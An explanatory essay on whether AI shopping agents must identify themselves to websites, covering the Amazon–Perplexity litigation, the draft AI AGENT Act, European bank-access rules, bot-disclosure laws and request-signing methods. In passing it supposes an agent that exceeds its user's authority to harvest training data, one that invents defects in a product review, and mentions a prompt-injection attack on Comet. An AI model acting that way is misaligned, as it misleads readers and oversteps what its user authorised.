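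Two directories of web bots support the claim about identification. Known Agents' *What is AmazonBuyForMe?* lists the agent under that name, and Botcrawl's *Amazon Buy For Me* gives its label as "Agent/AmazonBuyForMe", the format that Amazon demands of others. But retailers can't be sure that a request with this label comes from Amazon, because anyone could use the name and, according to Known Agents, Amazon has published no way to check.

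Amazon seems to follow its own rule on labels, but retailers have complained that it didn't ask their permission to list their products. Perplexity's lawyers told the appeals court that Buy for Me had grown from 65,000 products to more than half a million, often without the retailers' knowledge, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. They said the products included Perplexity's own merchandise. Amazon says retailers can opt out at any time, The Information reports. One merchant told Modern Retail (2026) that she had to email Amazon to have her products removed.

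This is less inconsistent than Perplexity's lawyers suggest. Amazon's terms for its own store also admit labelled agents until Amazon asks them to leave. But Amazon has engineers who watch its traffic, while a small retailer may not know there is anything to object to. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes how Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and didn't sell on Amazon, found out around Christmas 2025. She noticed a run of orders from email addresses that read like gibberish followed by "buyforme.amazon".

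## The case for disclosure in return for access

Amazon asks operators to identify their agents but can still turn those agents away, so an operator that complies gets nothing in return. People who hold the third view think a service should have to let in an agent that identifies itself, unless the service has a good reason to refuse.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues make the fullest case for disclosure in return for access in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). They are academics in philosophy, law, public policy and computer science, except Boulos, who works at the AI company Imbue. They write from the consumer's side and don't try to weigh every interest at stake.

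### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

Their starting point is close to Perplexity's. Under a principle they call *delegation*, anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, because a person who acts on someone else's authority needs no separate permission. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, where a hospital that ignores the relative is ignoring the patient. The comparison fits a blind customer who can't use the shop's pages without help better than it fits Ana, who could order the cartridge herself in two minutes.

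Services already limit delegation between people. A newspaper may forbid a subscriber to lend her subscription to a neighbour, who might otherwise buy one. Pattison and colleagues answer that an agent gets no benefit from the article and would never have been a paying reader. That is true of the software, but its operator may want the text to train its models. Pattison and colleagues would treat an agent that collects training data on the side as having exceeded its user's authority, so it would lose its protection. But the newspaper would have trouble finding out, since it sees only a request for the article.

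They disagree with Perplexity about transparency, arguing that agents should have to identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and that services should have to publish what they let agents do, what they block and why.

Delegation cannot work without this disclosure. A service can honour Ana's authority only if it can tell her assistant from a program using a stolen password, and an unlabelled agent with a valid login looks the same as a malicious one. Unwelcome bots also far outnumber assistants. Pattison and colleagues cite figures from Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic. At the peak in 2025, programs collecting training data sent up to 32 times as much traffic to the sites Cloudflare protects as agents working for users did. A right of access that covered every bot would admit those programs too.

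Their last principle, *proportional restriction*, allows a service to limit agents only in proportion to concrete risks, and it depends on disclosure too. They want evidence about the kind of agent in question, but a shop that can't tell agents apart has no such evidence and can only block or admit them all. Similarly, users need the service to disclose its restrictions. If the shop secretly slows down Ana's assistant, she will probably blame the assistant, and she can't object to a restriction she doesn't know about.

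A restriction can be judged by a test from constitutional law: it must serve its stated aim, no milder measure may be able to achieve that aim, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. Suppose assistants load the shop's pages so often that the server slows down. The risk is real, since platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request may cause twenty times a person's traffic. Blocking every agent would solve the problem, but it fails the test because a cap on requests per minute would solve it too.

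A service need not wait for harm before restricting an agent if researchers' deliberate attacks on it show a credible way for harm to happen. By that standard, Brave's successful attack on Comet might have justified Amazon in restricting the agent until Perplexity fixed the flaw, even though the appeals court found Amazon's evidence weak.

Protecting a service's own rival agent would not count as a good reason, and neither would making it hard for customers to leave. Pattison and colleagues think lost advertising revenue is probably not a ground for a ban either, because the law lets people use ad blockers. But they also accept restrictions based on cost, so a small publisher whose advertising no longer covers the cost of its traffic could argue that its restrictions are allowed.

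They do allow some places, such as support groups, to exclude agents altogether, as long as the service justifies the exception. They discuss TomWikiAssist, an agent that began editing Wikipedia in March 2026. After volunteers noticed it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. They consider the ban compatible with their principles, since a few hundred such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check edits.

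Pattison and colleagues leave unclear how much the agent has to disclose. They clearly want the service to learn which agent is acting and on whose authority. In their summary they add the agent's purpose, but in the detailed argument they drop that as a separate duty and ask only that the agent stay within its authority. This matters to the shop because, if it knows only that Ana authorised the assistant, it has no reason to question an order for ten cartridges.

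### Authorised but unnamed

When Ana is logged in, the shop already has her name, so naming her again doesn't reduce her privacy. But she can read a newspaper's free pages or compare prices for a medical device without telling anyone who she is. If her assistant had to name her there, she would lose her anonymity by using it. Pattison and colleagues suggest that in such cases an agent should by default be able to show that someone has authorised it without revealing who.

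Someone the newspaper trusts, perhaps the agent's operator, would have to vouch for the agent. Ana would then be anonymous to the newspaper but not to the operator. The proof would also have to look different on each visit, or the newspaper could link her visits and build a profile of her without knowing her name.

The same idea could help with accounts held under invented names. In Ana's support group, for example, a label could show that a program wrote a reply for a member, without revealing her real name.

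Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that each request carry standard lines giving the agent's identity, the human it represents and what it intends to do. Websites would publish their rules for agents in a file called agents.txt, and would limit the rate of agents' requests instead of blocking agents outright, as many now do. The agent would inherit the person's rights and obligations, so if Ana has to pay to read something, her assistant does too.

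The statement of intent is the useful addition, because the shop could compare "reorder one cartridge" with the order that arrives. Naming the human on every request fits badly with pages that anyone may read anonymously. Bandara and colleagues also compare their new lines to the User-Agent string, which any client can falsify. A service that has to admit agents based on what they disclose needs some way to check it.

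### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would turn much of this into law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor. The bill is pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine.

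The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Warner released for comment on 29 June, describes the mechanism in detail. The lawyers' account of the introduced bill matches the draft on the main points: a user's right to delegate, a separate interface for agents, registration, and review of refusals.

The draft covers only services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in at least one month of the past year. Ana's office supply shop would almost certainly be too small, so suppose she lives in the United States and wants an agent to shop for her on Amazon. It would go roughly like this:

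1. The operator registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC may let operators vouch for themselves at this stage. It or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
2. Ana designates the agent as her representative on Amazon. She may designate more than one.
3. The agent sends its requests through an interface that Amazon maintains for agents. Amazon can verify that a request is on Ana's behalf, by a method that the FTC has to work out.
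4. Amazon lets the agent do what Ana could do herself and nothing more.
5. If Ana changes her mind, she revokes the agent's authority, and the system passes this on to Amazon promptly.

Amazon would learn all four things an agent can disclose. Using the interface would show that software is acting, the register would identify the operator, and the verified request would show who authorized the agent. The draft also defines a protected agent as one with limited scope, and it directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or write standards for credentials that include those limits.

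In return, Amazon would have to admit the agent on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. It could refuse an agent whose operator had not registered, one that repeatedly helped with fraud or malicious activity, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set security and privacy standards, but only as far as "reasonably necessary to address a threat", and it would have to file them with the FTC for publication.

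An operator that failed those standards would get the reasons in writing and 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that number in brackets because it is still open. Amazon could keep the agent out in the meantime, but it would have to report the refusal to the FTC, which would publish the report without personal or sensitive business information. The operator could then appeal, and the FTC could order Amazon to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or if the information Amazon submitted did not support it. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision.

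These grounds are narrower than the ones Pattison and colleagues accept. The draft's list includes no ground for a large social network to reserve a support group for people, even though the draft expressly gives agents the right to manage a user's posts and interactions. The FTC could write special terms for sensitive commercial settings, but it is unclear whether a support group would qualify. The draft also doesn't require anyone to tell the other members that an agent is writing.

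As lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine point out, the bill also does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform "as" the user. That arrangement started the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. The bill would not forbid an agent like Comet's Assistant from working this way, but it would not give it a right of access either. To get that right, the agent would have to stop using Ana's pages and go through the agents' interface.

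### Budgeting apps and bank passwords

European law has imposed a similar exchange on banks. For years, budgeting apps and payment companies asked customers for their online banking passwords and logged in as them, a practice called *screen scraping*. To the bank, these logins looked like the customer's own. German banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter their security codes on other companies' websites. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that those terms broke competition law, in a case involving the payment company Sofort.

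The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, gave these companies a right of access and ended their anonymity. Under Article 66, companies that start payments for a customer must identify themselves to the bank each time they start one. Under Article 67, apps that only read account information, such as budgeting apps, must identify themselves in every session. Both need the customer's explicit consent, and the apps may use the data only for the service the customer asked for.

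The bank has to let them in even if it has no contract with them. Under Article 68 it can refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it has to report the refusal to its regulator. If a payment company causes an unauthorised payment, the directive has the bank refund the customer first and then recover the money from the company. By contrast, Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers note that the AI AGENT Act doesn't divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and operators when an agent exceeds its authority.

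Under technical rules for European banks that took effect in September 2019, companies identify themselves with a digital certificate that includes their authorisation number. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates national regulators, had wanted companies to stop using customers' own pages wherever a bank offered a separate interface, but the European Commission insisted on a fallback. If a bank's interface failed to answer five requests in a row within 30 seconds, a company could return to the customer's pages, as long as the bank could still identify it. So a program can work through a customer's ordinary pages and still disclose who runs it, a case the American bill leaves out.

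Customers gained a legal way to use these apps, and banks could see who was connecting, but some banks built poor interfaces or made them tedious to use. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority issued an opinion on these obstacles, such as making customers type in their account numbers and authenticate more often than necessary. When the Commission proposed new rules in June 2023, it acknowledged that companies still had trouble getting reliable access.

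Its proposed Payment Services Regulation would require most banks to offer a dedicated interface, but not to keep a permanent fallback. It would also list prohibited obstacles and give customers a dashboard where they could see which companies had access and withdraw it. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the new rules in November 2025.

Banking was an easier case than shopping will be. Banks already had licences and regulators, and most budgeting apps need only a balance and a list of transactions. An agent on Amazon might search, compare, write a review, return a parcel or change an address. The American bill would require the service to offer competing agents "functionally equivalent" access, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers expect disputes over what that means. European banks were able to frustrate requests for a list of transactions, and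 a shop with hundreds of functions would have many more opportunities to obstruct agents.

### Who has to register

Big operators can handle the paperwork, but many people run agents on their own behalf, and the American draft counts them as operators too. If Ana ran a free assistant on her laptop and wanted it to use Amazon's interface, she would have to register with the FTC and meet an operator's duties, such as keeping real-time records of what the agent did for her.

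One reason to include Ana is that if people who run their own agents were exempt, a thief could claim to be one of them. The FTC could make registration a short online form, since the draft lets it accept an operator's own declaration. But Ana would be both operator and user, so identifying the operator would identify her. Only people who used a company's product could then have an authorised but unnamed agent.

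Europe's bank interfaces are a discouraging example. They are open to regulated firms that hold the right certificate, which a hobbyist who writes a program to read her own account can't normally get. She has to go through a licensed company, which then sees her transactions. Small firms can register to read account data under lighter rules than banks face, but they still need professional insurance.

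Registration also gives a government agency influence over whose agents may operate. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, connects this to *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. She thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. The draft's certification bodies would only partly reduce this problem, because the FTC decides which of them to recognise and can remove an operator from the register.

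### What guaranteed access costs the service

Services object that they own their computers and should not have to serve their rivals' customers. American competition law mostly supports their position. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors, and Pattison and colleagues accept that a right of access would need new legislation. They argue on moral grounds that platforms should not dictate how people reach them, because platforms present themselves as neutral marketplaces and forums, partly to avoid responsibility for what users do there.

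That argument is weak against a shop that sells its own goods, or a small website that has never claimed to be a neutral forum. The 50-million threshold excludes most such cases from the American bill. But the bill would also do nothing for customers of smaller services, which could still refuse any agent.

Goodman recalls an older precedent, the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, in which American regulators made telephone companies let customers attach their own devices to the network. She credits such interventions with bringing more competition and new products. But agents, unlike telephones, are vulnerable to prompt injection, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers ask how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways into a platform.

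The draft handles cost better than security. It lets a platform charge for access beyond a reasonable volume, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing it, and operators may ask the FTC to review the fee. European banks could not charge in this way, because they could not make access depend on a contract. They had to build interfaces that earned them nothing, which helps explain why some were bad. Amazon probably could not add lost advertising revenue to the fee, because it is hard to describe as a cost "of providing such access".

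Goodman's more basic doubt is that the law would depend on technology that does not exist yet. The draft requires a record of what an agent did, but she argues that a reliable record would also have to explain why, and that current systems can't explain their own reasoning in a trustworthy way. A platform that suspected an agent of working against its user might therefore be unable to prove it. She does not think this rules out the law, because legal deadlines can push engineers to develop the missing technology.

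### Disclosure without access

The most serious risk for users is that lawmakers will require agents to identify themselves without also creating a right of access. A duty to label agents is short and easy to explain, while a right of access needs interfaces, technical standards, a regulator and a way to settle disputes. Pattison and colleagues themselves think that transparency, including a duty on services to disclose their restrictions, is the most plausible target for legislation. If a legislature stopped there, Ana's assistant would identify itself and the shop would disclose that it refuses all assistants. She could use her assistant elsewhere only if another shop accepted it.

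Pattison and colleagues do see some value in that. Customers who know which services block their agents can switch, and the FTC might already be able to act against a company that secretly blocks agents while advertising full access. But this pressure is weakest against the largest services, where Ana has the fewest alternatives and a right of access matters most.

Access may come late even when the law requires it. Goodman notes that the European Union has had difficulty enforcing its rules on opening up large platforms, in cases against Meta and Apple. Under the American draft, an operator could register and meet its duties but still lack access while the FTC considered its appeal.

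The European payments directive applied from January 2018, some twenty months before the technical rules on identification took effect. During that time, a bank that was not ready for identified access could not use that as a reason to stop apps from continuing to log in as their customers. A rule for AI agents could work the same way, requiring them to identify themselves to a service only once it had a working means of access for agents that did so.

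## What the law requires today

No general law in the United States or the European Union requires Ana's assistant to tell a shop that it is software, or which company runs it. The closest rule is a European one that requires payment companies to identify themselves to banks, but it doesn't cover shops. Services that want agents to identify themselves have had to rely on their own terms or on laws written for other purposes; Amazon, for example, first relied on the law against hacking.

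### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" and obtains information from it. The government can prosecute, and a company that loses at least $5,000 in a year can sue. The Act does not require visitors to identify themselves. But if a service demands that an agent identify itself and the agent's operator ignores the demand, the service can withdraw its permission and argue that any later access by the agent is unauthorized.

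That argument relies on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it promised $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends, and its software sent invitations through the Facebook accounts of users who agreed. Facebook told the company by letter to stop and blocked its network address. Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued.

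Facebook's users had willingly shared their logins with Power Ventures, and the judges accepted that this might have given the company permission at first. Facebook's cease-and-desist letter ended that permission. The judges compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank may throw him out and ban him from returning, even if his friend gave him permission to open the box. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

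The same judges held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The service has to do something more, as Facebook did by writing to the company. By the autumn of 2025, Amazon had similarly complained to Perplexity's executives, put up a technical barrier and sent a formal letter.

On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, sided with Amazon and issued an injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems while the case continues. Cooley explains that she found the access unauthorised whether or not customers had permitted it. But Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that she thought the question was close. About a week later, two appeals judges suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's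 AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

### Who "accessed" Amazon

The three judges who decided the appeal on 4 August 2026 did not rule on whether Amazon had validly withdrawn its permission. They asked who had accessed Amazon's computers in the first place, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder.
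2. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, because only the user's browser exchanges data with the store.
3. The Assistant cannot be the one who accesses Amazon, because the Act punishes "whoever" does so, and that word covers people and companies but not tools.
4. So it is the user who enters the store, with the Assistant's help.

Power Ventures did not prevent this conclusion, because the judges in that case had concentrated on permission and, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) puts it, assumed access "without extended analysis". The judges also considered a 2022 case in which Meta had failed to show that a browser extension accessed its servers. That extension only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user. The judges acknowledged that Comet's Assistant does more, but Perplexity's own servers still had no contact with Amazon's.

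The judges also had another reason to read the Act narrowly. The same words define a crime, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour, a principle called the *rule of lenity*. If Perplexity had illegally accessed Amazon's computers, then customers who used the Assistant had helped it do so, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose them to prosecution. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed too. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data, but SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the judges still looked for the person who caused the access, and again concluded that it was the user.

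The most doubtful step in this reasoning is treating the Assistant's access as the user's. A company counts as a person under the Act, and a person can break in using a tool. Amazon argued that servers that direct the Assistant through a customer's account are hardly passive. The judges answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entry. Commenting on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, whose software, as he understands it, ticket brokers ran to buy up seats. He suggests that a software company may become the responsible party if it does enough for its users and crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line".

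The ruling was preliminary, and the judges kept it narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose operator's servers contact the website directly, could still lead to liability. Courts outside the western states may disagree with the ruling.

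The ruling does not decide whether agents should identify themselves. The court mentions Perplexity's refusal to label the Assistant when it describes the dispute, but does not rely on it in its reasoning. The Assistant would still have been the user's tool if it had been labelled. Even *Power Ventures* creates no duty to disclose, because the company's offence was continuing after Facebook told it to stop, and an agent could do the same while identifying itself in every request.

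The ruling may still affect how much agents disclose by influencing how operators design them. Ropes & Gray's lawyers consider an agent less risky under the CFAA if the user's own device stays the point of contact with the service. That design also keeps the operator's network address out of the shop's log, so an operator that chooses it to reduce legal risk also discloses less to the shop.

### After the ruling

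Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September 2026, MediaPost reported.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. The complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on what those servers do.

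Other claims remain possible. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers mention *trespass to chattels* (interfering with someone else's property), *tortious interference* (here, inducing customers to break their contracts with Amazon), and violations of the federal ban on bypassing technical locks that protect copyrighted works.

For event tickets, Congress has gone further with the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which forbids getting around the controls that sellers use to enforce purchase limits at larger public events. If Ana's assistant evades such a control while buying her concert tickets, it may break federal law. The Act doesn't require the assistant to identify itself, so it can buy tickets without doing so if it stays within the limits and leaves the controls alone.

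### Bot-disclosure laws

Some laws require bots to identify themselves, but legislators passed them mainly out of concern that people might mistake a program for a human.

California's law, in sections 17940 to 17943 of its Business and Professions Code, has applied since July 2019. It forbids anyone to use a bot to communicate with another person in California online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". To break the law, the bot's user must also aim to deceive the other person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

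The law defines a bot as an automated online account where all or nearly all the actions and posts do not come from a person. Ana's shop account is not a bot while she regularly uses it herself, even if her assistant places some of the orders. The definition fits a fake social media profile much better than the account of a real customer who shares her login with software.

The law's definition of "person" includes companies, so a shop could in principle count as the person misled. But the deception has to concern the content of the communication, and an order for one cartridge that Ana wants and will pay for is not deceptive.

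Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (human beings) to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. The duty applies even without bad intent, but not where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act's preamble gives the risk of impersonation and deception as the reason for the rule. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

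The provider must inform people, and for Ana's assistant the provider is normally its operator. Ana has no duties under the article because the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as "deployers".

The second paragraph of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect where they came from, although systems already on the market in August 2026 got some extra time. The mark shows that a program wrote a message, but not who operated or authorised the program. The requirement also doesn't cover actions such as clicking "buy", which produce no content to mark.

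Newer American state laws mostly protect consumers from businesses. Since 2025, Maine has required anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with a consumer to give clear notice if the chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the customer clearly asks. If the shop's support desk used a chatbot, these laws could require the shop to tell Ana, but they would not require Ana's assistant to tell the shop anything.

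Applied to three things the assistant might do, the texts give these results:

| Act | California | AI Act, Article 50 | Maine and Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing "buy" | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Writing to the shop's human support staff | Almost certainly no duty | Probably a duty on the operator, if the assistant writes on its own | No duty |
| Posting a review in Ana's name | Possible duty if the assistant runs nearly the whole account and Ana means to mislead readers | Probably no duty to tell readers; a duty to mark the text for software | Almost certainly no duty |

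The message to the support desk is the hardest case to decide under European law. If the wrong cartridge arrives and the assistant exchanges several messages with an employee who thinks she is writing to Ana, a program is dealing directly with a person who doesn't know it. An operator could object that it designed the assistant to interact with Ana, and that writing to other people is incidental. This objection is weak if the operator advertises an assistant that handles customer service for its users. It is stronger if the assistant only drafts a message that Ana reads and sends, because the employee is then dealing with Ana. The European Commission began consulting on guidelines for the article in September 2025, but its guidelines do not bind the courts.

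If the shop's support desk is a chatbot, Article 50 does not require the assistant to identify itself, even though a mistaken refund may cost the shop just as much.

People who read a review do not exchange messages with the assistant, so the relevant part of Article 50 is its separate rule on published AI-written text. That rule covers only text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and a cartridge review is unlikely to qualify. Readers will care more about whether the review is true than about whether AI wrote it. An American rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to write or sell reviews that falsely imply the reviewer has used the product. If Ana tells her assistant that the ink smudges and it writes up her complaint, nobody has misrepresented anything. If the assistant invents the smudges, the review is false whether or not it carries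 an AI label. It is unclear whether the operator, whose software made up the text, would then count as having written it under the American rule.

### Clauses on agents in terms of service

A contract can require agents to identify themselves even where no statute does, and Amazon's terms do. Other services forbid agents. The eBay user agreement that took effect in February 2026 bans automated access without eBay's permission. Its examples include "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" (bots that run on large language models), and any process that tries to place orders "without human review". LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members to use "bots or other unauthorized automated methods" to access the service, send messages, or write and share posts.

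These clauses contain no exception for an agent that identifies itself. On eBay, a label would show that Ana was breaking the agreement, so a user who wants to keep her account has a reason to prefer an assistant that doesn't identify itself. Amazon's terms are more favorable to agents that identify themselves, but even those agents must leave if Amazon asks.

Smaller shops may never have written their own clause. In July 2025 Shopify, which supplies the software for many online shops, added a notice to those shops' robots.txt files, where websites publish instructions for automated visitors. The notice said that "checkouts are for humans" and prohibited buying agents that complete a payment without a final review step. If the office supply shop Ana uses runs on Shopify, her assistant could read the notice, but Ana probably never would, so it would be hard to argue that she had agreed to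 it.

### Who is exposed when an agent breaks the terms

A service's contract is normally with the customer. A footnote in the August ruling preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon used that power in September 2026 against Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Constantin reports that Amazon blocked the agent after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it, and that one of Amazon's complaints was that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. But the warning appeared to customers, telling them that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to.

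This makes responsibility hard to assign. Ana has accepted the terms but may not know what her assistant's User-Agent string contains, because the operator writes it, and the operator may never have accepted the terms.

In practice Ana mainly risks losing her account or having her orders cancelled. A shop could sue her for breach of contract, but one correctly paid order for a cartridge causes almost no loss, and suing customers is bad for business. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users, since the court has found that they are the ones who access the store. The ruling makes that possible in theory, but under *Power Ventures* breaking terms of use is not enough for such a claim, and the August judges were reluctant to treat customers as criminals. Ana would face a greater legal risk if Amazon had closed her account and she then got back in.

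Services have more to gain from suing operators. An operator that opened its own account has probably accepted the service's terms, which is how hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, lost its case. The Ninth Circuit's 2022 CFAA ruling favored hiQ, but according to Ropes & Gray, the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Perplexity managed its own Amazon accounts for "Buy with Pro" in 2024, so Amazon may try a similar argument about that service. It is less obvious that the terms of those accounts would govern what Perplexity's software later did in customers' accounts.

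If the operator never accepted the service's terms, the service can try suing for tortious interference. It would have to show that the operator knew about the contract, deliberately caused customers to break it, and caused a loss as a result. Amazon's letters make Perplexity's knowledge easy to prove. The loss is harder to prove because customers who used Comet were still buying from Amazon, though Amazon could point to lost advertising revenue or the cost of tracing the agent. If the terms required agents to identify themselves, this claim would be the closest a court could come to enforcing that rule against an operator that never agreed to it.

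Trespass to chattels is better suited to automated traffic that burdens a service's computers. In 2000 eBay used it to stop Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site whose programs sent eBay around 100,000 requests a day. In 2003 California's Supreme Court held, in a case about an ex-employee's emails to Intel staff, that the claim requires damage to a computer system or interference with its working. An agent that loads a few pages for Ana does neither, though a very popular agent might slow down a small shop's site.

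Ana may have stronger protection against such clauses in Europe. Under a 1993 directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. A term requiring agents to carry a label would probably pass that test more easily than one banning all agents, including those that blind customers need in order to shop. Competition law may also limit what a powerful service can forbid. Germany's competition authority, for example, acted against banks' terms that barred customers from sharing security codes.

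## What an agent can prove about itself

A rule that agents must identify themselves helps a shop only if the shop can tell whether their statements are true. Engineers have built or proposed several ways for Ana's assistant to back up its claims to the office supply shop. These methods differ in how much the shop must do to use them and in how many of the four facts they cover: that software is acting, who runs it, who authorised it and what it may do.

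### Names and network addresses

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to put its name in the User-Agent string, but any program can copy that name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adds that agents may have to use a browser's name there, as Vivaldi does, for pages to display properly.

Some operators also publish the network addresses that their agents use. Google's *Changelog* shows that the company did this in March 2026 for agents that act on a user's request. If a request uses the name Google-Agent, a shop can check whether it came from an address on Google's list. An impostor can copy the name but can't easily use Google's addresses, because the shop's replies would go to Google.

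The lists work less well for smaller operators. Many rent computers from a cloud company, which publishes the addresses as its own, and little links them to the operator renting them. Buying a block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation because of its previous owner.

A list is no use at all for an agent like Comet's Assistant, whose requests come from Ana's home address.

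### A signature on every request

Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google propose a method called *Web Bot Auth*. It uses a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The operator makes signatures with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check them with the public key. The method is safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

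For Ana's order, it would go like this:

1. The operator puts its public key in a file at a fixed place on its own website.
2. When the assistant confirms the order, the operator's software computes a signature from parts of the request and the private key. It adds the result to the request, along with the information the shop needs to check it.
3. The shop reads the operator's web address in the request, fetches the key file from that address and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the file, so it doesn't have to fetch it again for every click.

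The request then carries three extra lines, called headers:

```
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1781289727; expires=1781290027;
    keyid="NFcWBst6..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:gHzpLNeHaHIO...:
```

Signature-Agent gives the address where the shop can find the key. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, here the shop's domain name ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent line. It also identifies the key that made the signature and gives the times when the signature becomes valid and expires, in seconds since 1970, which here are five minutes apart. The last line is the signature itself. The request still carries Ana's cookie and the User-Agent string.

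Anyone can write any address in the Signature-Agent line, so Meunier and Major forbid services from applying a rule to an address until they have fetched the key and checked the signature. Otherwise a bot could misbehave under a competitor's address and get the competitor blocked.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that the check does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They also exclude the user's identity and delegation from the method.

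Suppose a thief copies Ana's session cookie and uses it to place an order through a commercial agent that signs its requests. The shop would receive a genuine signature and a valid cookie, and could not tell that Ana had nothing to do with the order.

The signature also doesn't always show who the operator is. An address such as chatgpt.com identifies a company because people already know who owns it. From an unfamiliar address, the shop learns only that it is dealing with the same party as last time. That helps the shop decide whether to trust a regular visitor, but to claim its money back, it still has to find out who owns the address.

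Meunier and Major designed the signing method for honest agents that want services to recognise them. An operator that a shop has blocked can set up a new address or stop signing. Meunier and Major warn services not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, since most web requests, from both people and programs, are unsigned.

Web Bot Auth would not have settled the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because Perplexity could have put Comet's name in the User-Agent string at any time and didn't want to. Signatures help when an agent is willing to give its name but others might misuse that name. They would help Amazon's Buy for Me agent, which labels its requests in a way retailers can't check.

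An operator can also sign other lines, including a statement of what the agent intends to do. That would improve on the proposal by Bandara and colleagues, in which any program could falsify the statement of intent. The shop would still have to trust the operator about what Ana wanted.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

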